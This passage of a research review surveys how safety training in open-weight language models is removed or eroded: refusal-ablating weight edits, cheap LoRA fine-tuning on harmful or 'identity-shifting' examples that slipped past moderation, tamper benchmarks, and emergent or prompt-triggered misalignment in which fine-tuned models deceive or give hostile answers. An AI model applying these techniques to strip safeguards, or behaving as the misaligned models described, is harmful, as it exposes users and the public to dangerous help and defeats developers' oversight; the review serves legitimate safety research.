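They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a safe answer written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also used them for harmful requests it had not seen. It seems to learn a stock refusal much like any other set phrase. At the start of training, the size of the gradient at the output layer was 58.6 for the refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence and 7.3 for the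 request-specific answers. This means the fixed sentences were much further than the request-specific answers from what the model would have written without the training.

To measure how much safety training was retained, the researchers safety-trained three base models on different kinds of answers and then fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning.

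| Model | Answers used in safety training | Before (%) | After (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Request-specific | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Request-specific | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Request-specific | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 |

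Every model ended up safer with request-specific answers, but part of this advantage existed from the start. The rise in harmful responses was clearly smaller only for Llama, and it was larger for Qwen. The request-specific answers were long, averaging 117 words for Llama, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient measurements don't separate the effect of length from that of relevance. Even with these answers, all three models ended up responding harmfully to more than half of the requests.

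### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for safety behaviour in the weights of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions, then picked out the weights that mattered for the first but not the second. Removing less than 3% of the model's weights, chosen this way, eliminated nearly all refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model. They also analysed the ranks of each weight matrix, which are the independent directions in which it can change its output, and found that removing fewer than 100 out of 4,096 (about 2.5%) severely weakened refusals. Other researchers have linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activations.

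Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful. Souly and colleagues found that this kind of count greatly overstates harm, so the result is better evidence that the model stopped refusing than that it gave useful harmful answers. The effect on general ability is also harder to judge than it looks, because guessing would average about 38% on the six tests used. The model's average accuracy started at 58% and stayed above 50% after the weights were removed, but a fall to 50% would erase two-fifths of its margin over chance.

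Safety and general ability are only partly separate. Accuracy fell to about 35% when the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first excluding those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This makes sense because a model has to interpret a request before it can identify it as harmful.

Wei and colleagues froze the 48% of weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary examples. The model then failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests, the same share as when nothing was frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only when they fine-tuned on 10 examples. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can create new routes around the original safety mechanism. Since fine-tuning doesn't need to change that mechanism, the mechanism's small size can't fully explain why a small change can undo safety training.

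### The dispute over safety subspaces

A subspace is the set of all changes someone can make by combining a few chosen directions. If safety had its own subspace, a developer could protect or repair it without affecting the model's other abilities. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) claim in *LSSF* to have found one that is stable and isolated from general ability. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to sort news articles by topic, after which the models refused only 9% and 4% of the harmful requests in one test. Adding back the safety component restored refusals to 100% in both models and changed sorting accuracy by no more than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the repair works, but weaker evidence that the subspace contains only safety, because sorting news uses a small part of what these models can do.

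Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached the opposite conclusion from tests on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest directions in the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Next they fine-tuned copies of the safety-trained model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and calculated how much of each update lay in the candidate subspace:

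share = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the update, PΔ is the part of it inside the subspace, and the double bars denote a matrix's overall size. The share was about the same for mathematics as for harmful answers, and about the same as in a random subspace. The candidate directions had stronger effects than random ones, but they strengthened whatever the model was learning, whether mathematics or harmful behaviour. When Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture with 20% harmful examples, removing the candidate directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

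The results of these studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wei and colleagues excluded what safety and general ability had in common before running their main test, while Ponkshe and colleagues used the strongest directions without excluding the overlap. Both found that safety and general ability overlap heavily in those directions. They still disagree about whether a separate safety component remains once the overlap is removed, and Wei and colleagues' evidence for one comes from a single family of models.

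Defences based on such subspaces have had uneven results. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on data with 5% unsafe examples and tried an existing method that keeps updates within an estimated safety subspace. That method reduced harmful compliance from 48.9% to 4.0% in Gemma-3-4B but had no benefit in Llama-3.2-3B, where the rate was 60.6% without it and 62.1% with it. Their own, more gradual correction brought both models below 2% and kept most of the improvement in following instructions. This is more selective than Ponkshe and colleagues' findings would suggest, although the experiments used a single random seed and identified refusals by their wording.

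### The pull of the pretraining data

Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance makes a model tend to return to its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They measure how well a model fits a dataset by how far it can compress it, since predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ a small amount of new data. Their theorem states that, as D₃ grows,

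rate of loss on D₂ ≈ k × rate of loss on D₁, with k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical pattern, which the researchers identify as its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning usually uses the new data alone. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect rapid loss of safety behaviour, but experiments are needed to show that this happens.

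In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained them to imitate one another. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. In another experiment, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The same thing happened with positive and negative film reviews, so the effect isn't unique to safety. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

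The models in these experiments may not have become less safe by returning to their pretraining behaviour, because the second stage trained them directly to give unsafe answers. The decline in safety levelled off, as Ji and colleagues expected, but that might also have happened because the models had already learned what they could from the unsafe examples.

### Implications for defences

Most of these accounts are compatible. Safety training could require few dimensions of change, act mainly on the opening of an answer, and use little data, all at once. The conflict is over whether any part of a model's weights is specific to safety.

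However, the accounts support different defences. If safety training is shallow, developers should train models to recover from harmful openings, or limit how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful examples, 4.6% of its answers were harmful with such a limit, compared with 88.9% without it. A company can impose this limit on customers of its fine-tuning service, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Zhang and colleagues' results support using safe answers that address the particular request.

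Wei and colleagues propose making the safety-related weights harder to separate from the rest, so that removing them would also damage the model. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, much of this overlap already exists and has not prevented fine-tuning from weakening refusals. If the elasticity account is right, adding more safety examples of the same kind would help little. Removing harmful material from the pretraining data should help more, because a model that returned to its pretraining behaviour would then be less harmful. Ji and colleagues consider this effective but expensive.

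These results do not prove that durable safety training is impossible. The measurements describe particular models and training methods, and the one theorem compares rates of loss without setting a minimum on the data or computing power an attacker would need.

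## Experiments that remove safety training on purpose

Since 2023, researchers have removed the safety training from open-weight models to find out how much data, money and computing power this takes. The earliest experiments needed very little of each. Later ones compare many models and methods under the same rules, and measure how removal affects a model's other abilities. Those abilities matter because a model that complies with every harmful request but answers badly is of little use to an attacker.

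### The first demonstrations

Two groups published experiments of this kind in October 2023. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful questions with answers, whereas the safety training they undid had, by their count, used about 100,000 examples. They report that one hour of GPU time was enough to make a model produce harmful content. All their examples were single exchanges in English, but the altered models also complied in longer conversations and in languages such as French and Chinese, so they had apparently learned to comply in general.

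Yang and colleagues trained all the weights, and their hardware was too limited to do this with larger models. LoRA made a larger model affordable to fine-tune. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. They compressed the frozen weights, used a single GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples.

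The 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%) before fine-tuning and 5 (0.6%) afterwards. Another 103 questions concerned copyright, which the training examples had not covered. With these included, the altered model refused only 1.9% of all the questions. General ability did not suffer, with accuracy going from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Fine-tuning also worked far better than a simple jailbreak. In another test, the original Llama 2 chat models refused between 35% and 55% of jailbroken requests, while the altered 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none with the same jailbreak.

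The refusal count is fairly trustworthy because a person read all 886 answers from the altered model, in addition to an automatic search for refusal phrases. However, neither check measured whether the answers were correct or useful. Lermen and colleagues thought models of that generation had limited potential for misuse, but they were more concerned about later ones. They kept the altered weights, the training data and the exact method private.

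### A search for the worst case

A single training run is a poor basis for comparing models or methods, because results depend heavily on the training settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families under the same rules. The models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, some have had post-training, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

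The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering:

- full fine-tuning on harmless text, which imitates accidental damage
- LoRA fine-tuning on harmless text
- full fine-tuning on harmful examples
- LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples
- fine-tuning on harmful examples in a language other than English
- three versions of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with jailbreak prompts
- an attack that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representations while it runs

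Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for each model and each of eight of the nine kinds of fine-tuning, or 6,720 trials in all. They tried the ninth kind at only one setting because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. They discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers to each question. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. Of the remaining trials, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

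Without this limit, the search tends to find models that comply with everything but have lost much of their competence. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B for maximum harmfulness reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18% (guessing would give about 10%). An attacker who wanted help with something difficult would have little use for such a model. StrongREJECT only partly accounts for this loss of competence, because a wrong answer can still be specific and convincing.

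The limit is rough. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so chance alone could move a score of 45% by about 4 points, nearly as much as the rule allows. MMLU-Pro is also used as a proxy for every other ability. When it fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. But scores on a test of biology research skills did not move with it at all. A model that meets the limit may therefore have lost or kept the skills that matter most for biological weapons.

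Even with the limit, every model, including the five versions built to resist tampering, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one kind of tampering. For ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst cases were between 0.86 and 0.90. The exact scores depend on the grader. Averaged over the malicious kinds of tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with the main grader and 0.76 with a second one. Picking the best of 40 trials also inflates a score slightly, although a real attacker would pick the best one too.

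### LoRA, full fine-tuning and larger models

Harmful fine-tuning scored an average of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. The most effective version of jailbreak-tuning, which also used LoRA, averaged 0.84 and produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Changing the training examples therefore helped an attacker slightly more than training all the weights did. These results support using LoRA to test whether refusals would survive full fine-tuning, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

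The attack on internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that the models resist the attack, because Hossain and colleagues did not search for its best settings.

They also ran a smaller search on two larger models.

| Model family | Tampering | Score at 8 billion parameters | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
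| Qwen3 | Harmful LoRA | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | Jailbreak-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Harmful LoRA | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |

The larger models had 30 trials instead of the smaller models' 40, and their harmful LoRA runs used 64 examples instead of 1,350. Both differences should have made high scores harder to reach, so the larger models are probably at least as easy to alter as the table suggests. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger models are harder to alter.

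### Opposite effects of post-training

In Qwen3, the post-trained model ended up safer after tampering than its base model, as one might expect because post-training includes safety training. Averaged over the malicious kinds of tampering, the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.76 for harmfulness and its base model 0.84. In Llama 3, the post-trained model ended up more harmful than its base model, most clearly at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. The second grader agreed on the direction in both families.

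The parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain the difference. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of harmful requests, while its base model refused 9%. The post-trained model's harmful answers were also slightly less specific and convincing. Both versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 10%, but the post-trained one gave slightly better answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that post-training had made Llama better at following instructions in general, and that this skill survived the tampering and made the harmful answers more detailed.

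A model can also score low after tampering because its ability is limited. The smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.76, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.84. The two models refused almost equally often (12% and 10%), so the small model's lower score came mainly from its poorer answers.

### Models trained to resist

Of the five resistant versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the one trained with TAR, which simulates tampering during training, did best. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, and after malicious tampering the model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the ordinary model. Answers in the wrong format caused part of the loss, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 24%. The 10% limit applied to this already reduced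 score, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may be lost competence, though the extra refusals are real.

A resistant version made with another method, CRL, was no better than the ordinary model against malicious tampering. After fine-tuning on harmless text, it scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three 8-billion-parameter models. Four changed the average score under malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing. Malicious tampering still produced average scores of at least 0.70 with these two defences. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

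Some of these failures may be due to how the researchers applied the defences. They used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit newer models, and they found no benefit from one defence even when they ran its inventors' own code. They therefore tuned two defences against a weaker attack, with shorter training and only 2% harmful data. One reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every score was still 0.82 or higher. Such a defence might help protect a company's fine-tuning service, but it would do little for an open-weight model.

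### Measuring the safety gap

StrongREJECT tests mostly everyday kinds of wrongdoing. For a developer worried about biological weapons, the important question is how much dangerous knowledge becomes available when the refusals go. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this by combining a capability evaluation with a safeguard evaluation:

effective dangerous capability = test accuracy × compliance rate

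For biology, accuracy is the model's score on WMDP-Bio, and the compliance rate is the share of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability after someone removes the safeguards, minus the value before.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the test questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After fine-tuning, its accuracy drops to 68%, but it complies with 95% of the requests, so its effective dangerous capability rises more than eighteenfold, to 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is 0.646 − 0.035 = 0.611.

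Dombrowski and colleagues used LoRA and 51 harmful examples to fine-tune Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of very different sizes. The last three columns of the table below were calculated from their accuracy and compliance figures, then rounded.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
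| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
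| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

In the Llama family, the gap doubles between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. It dips at 70 billion because that model already complied with 18% of the requests. An earlier 70-billion-parameter version, Llama 3.1, complied with 39%, so the gap depends on how a developer trained a model as well as on its size. The result for the largest model is not strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers had to use a different fine-tuning setup to fit it on their eight GPUs.

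The gap between an original model and its altered version can grow because the altered version is more dangerous or because the original refuses more, and both happened in the Qwen family. The two smallest Qwen models complied with about three-quarters of the requests before anyone altered them, so there was little safety training to remove. An attacker cares only about the capability after removal, which rises with size in the Llama family and levels off in the largest Qwen models. Four of the five original Llama models score 0.03 or less, so testing only the originals would show almost no difference between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

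The researchers also edited the weights directly, without any training, to stop the models from using an internal direction linked to refusal. This was more effective than fine-tuning. After the edit, Llama 3.3 70B complied with 99% of the biology requests, and its effective dangerous capability was 0.81 instead of 0.64. The gaps in the table therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve on this measure.

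The measure is coarse. A model with no knowledge of biology that always complied would score 0.25 by guessing. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless multiple-choice questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger. They would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with answers from experts, but knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk. No one in these experiments tried to carry out a harmful task with and without an altered model, so the results do not measure how much the compliance would help a real attacker.

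In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues describe the same procedure as a way for developers to produce helpful-only models, which are trained not to refuse, so that evaluators can measure capability without the safeguards. They warn that their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

### Damage to other abilities

Multiple-choice questions are evidently too simple to reveal some of the damage that harmful fine-tuning does to a model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test, both before and after harmful fine-tuning, but its written answers got worse. Dombrowski and colleagues asked it 100 harmless trivia questions that required written answers and had another language model rate their quality. The rating fell from 0.93 to 0.70. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.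 The direct weight edit left the 8-billion-parameter model at 0.92.

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared jailbreak-tuning with the direct edit on six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Three were ordinary chat models, and three were related models trained to reason at length before answering. Each method reduced refusals more on three of the six models, but jailbreak-tuning had worse side effects. Across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, performance fell by an average of 13.4% after jailbreak-tuning and 2.2% after the edit. When the models summarised long meetings, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by 41.2 percentage points after jailbreak-tuning and fell by 1.7 after the edit. Llama 3.1 8B's score for following instructions dropped from 79.9% to 30.9% with jailbreak-tuning and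 stayed at about 80% with the edit.

Halloran's conclusion that jailbreak-tuning is a poor way to produce capable malicious assistants is too general for the evidence, because Halloran tried only one fixed fine-tuning setting and used training data that was 98% ordinary text. Such a mixture can hide harmful examples from a company's filters, but an attacker with the weights doesn't need to hide them, and training mostly on unrelated text may itself have damaged the models. Lermen and colleagues found no loss on their two tests, and for every model, Hossain and colleagues found harmful settings that kept MMLU-Pro within the 10% limit. So fine-tuning can remove refusals without greatly reducing a model's measured knowledge, though an attacker may have to search for the right settings. Neither experiment rules out the factual errors that Halloran found, because neither made such errors part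 of its main test.

Halloran also tested a harmful skill directly by having each altered model try to jailbreak another model. Fine-tuning reduced how often the reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests from 45.4% to 21.7%, but its success rate against an ordinary Llama model also fell, from 64.6% to 35.2%. The direct edit instead raised the success rate to 70.4%. A model can therefore refuse less often while also losing the skill an attacker wants, and a compliance score alone doesn't measure that loss.

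Halloran partly reversed the direct edit by fine-tuning the edited models on ordinary instructions, which brought back some refusals in all six. Fine-tuning on harmless material can have the opposite effect on models that still have their original safety training. Hossain and colleagues found that it made models more harmful with very little loss of ability.

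## Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model may refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before, even when its training data contains nothing harmful and nobody meant to weaken its safeguards. Most fine-tuning is like this, with people training a model to answer customers in a house style or follow the conventions of a profession. Fine-tuning can also change the model's answers to harmless questions, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

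### Three levels of training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared training data at three levels of harmfulness. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and trained all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. The first level was openly harmful questions and answers. The second was 10 "identity-shifting" conversations, which contained nothing harmful but trained the model to act as an assistant that always obeys. The third was ordinary public instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly.

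The researchers tested each model on 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers with the worst rating, before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest result) | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
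| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The run with 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, whose checks of training data did not stop it. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the identity-shifting examples. The researchers used both of these datasets to simulate an attacker, and Alpaca and Dolly to simulate a customer with no bad intentions. The harmless data did less damage, but it still made GPT-3.5 Turbo more than five times as likely to give a fully harmful answer.

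Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate ranged from 0% to 5.5% because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When Llama was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches of examples generally made it more harmful, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected categories of request, so an average over all requests can hide a large change in one category.

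### Which harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning might weaken refusals simply because it changes the weights, or because of what the examples contain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They used LoRA to train 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. Both models then complied with substantially more unsafe requests. When the researchers instead trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, with the procedure otherwise unchanged, it lost much less of its safety.

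New content or an unfamiliar format therefore seems to cause most of the loss in safety. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to be the most harmful to safety. Fraser and colleagues also note that researchers had hardly studied the effect of the learning rate, so there is still little evidence for Qi and colleagues' result on it.

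Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data weakened safety only modestly in their tests. Harmless examples that the original model tended to refuse could do far more damage, because learning to answer them can teach the model to refuse less in general. This does not always happen. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 91% of the examples in one harmless dataset and 94% in another. It complied with 69% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the first dataset, but only 5% after fine-tuning on the second. The researchers attribute the difference to a superficial feature of the second dataset that let the model learn a narrow exception without changing its other refusals.

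That comparison used a single training run for each dataset and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance. If the explanation holds, a cybersecurity company could face a higher risk than a travel agency, because many of its legitimate questions sound like an attacker's. A scan for toxic content would not catch the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same point about harmless data in general and cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.

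*SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Fine-tuning reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on a test of medical knowledge stayed level, so a company that checked only medical accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals.

Comparisons of published medical models with their originals have given mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test with Japanese conversations, found that safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 6.40 to 4.85 in a 32-billion-parameter one. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the unsafe response rate rose from 20.7% to 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, while a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B became only slightly less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant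 Control* (2026) found that medical training consistently improved safety in the UltraMedical models but reduced it in three other families. These models differ in both data and training method, so the comparisons can't show which caused the changes in safety.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Every answer contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

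The original study had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention behind an answer matters, because giving flawed code to a teacher who requests it implies no malice.

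To measure the effect, researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how well the answer fits human values and interests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) follows the usual rule that an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude nonsense.

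In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and asked each of the eight questions 30 times. They trained all the weights of the GPT models through OpenAI's service and used rank-32 LoRA for the Qwen models. The table gives the average alignment rating.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
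|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The Qwen models also declined after training on secure code, the control, so insecure code explains only part of their decline. Qwen3's rating fell by 32.1 points after training on insecure code and by 11.0 points after training on secure code, a difference of 21.1 points. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a sample of 228 MMLU questions, so a general loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

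*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects has similar effects to training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. These results are a concern for companies that train on old support tickets or unchecked advice, although the experiment used datasets made up entirely of wrong answers, which a real company would be unlikely to have.

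The change to the weights can also be very small. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Turner and colleagues (2025) that produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which changes one weight matrix along one direction.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on alternating harmful and harmless data. It found that the model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while its responses to harmful questions changed little. A safeguard evaluation with only harmful requests could therefore miss the problem.

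### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

A company's fine-tuning dataset is more likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones than to be entirely bad. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format. When only 20% of the examples were insecure code, the rate with that format was still 22.3%.

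The researchers call this conditional misalignment, because the behaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training examples. The cue can also be the prompt's topic. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

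Further training on good examples reduced the problem but did not fully eliminate it. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of code-formatted questions. One of the original controls, models trained on insecure code for teaching, also showed hidden misalignment. The GPT-4.1 versions appeared normal on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned a class, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

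### Separating kinds of misalignment

Domingues and colleagues argue that eight questions and a single score are too crude to describe how a model has changed. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours:

- abusive content
- hostility to humanity
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination, or made-up facts
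- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user

For each behaviour, they calculate

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, the rate has risen by 0.20 out of a possible 0.50, so the shift is 0.4. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the behaviour appears every time. The researchers leave out items on the same subject as the training data, to avoid counting what the model was directly taught. Twelve of their 13 training datasets also have a harmless control with the same prompts but good answers, and these controls produced shifts close to zero.

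They trained eight open-weight models on each dataset with rank-32 LoRA. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship with size. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and LoRA left many of the parts that combine information between tokens untouched, so its small shift may reflect where the adapter was placed more than the model's resistance. Each combination had only one training run, which makes the differences between models less certain than the benchmark's narrow error ranges suggest.

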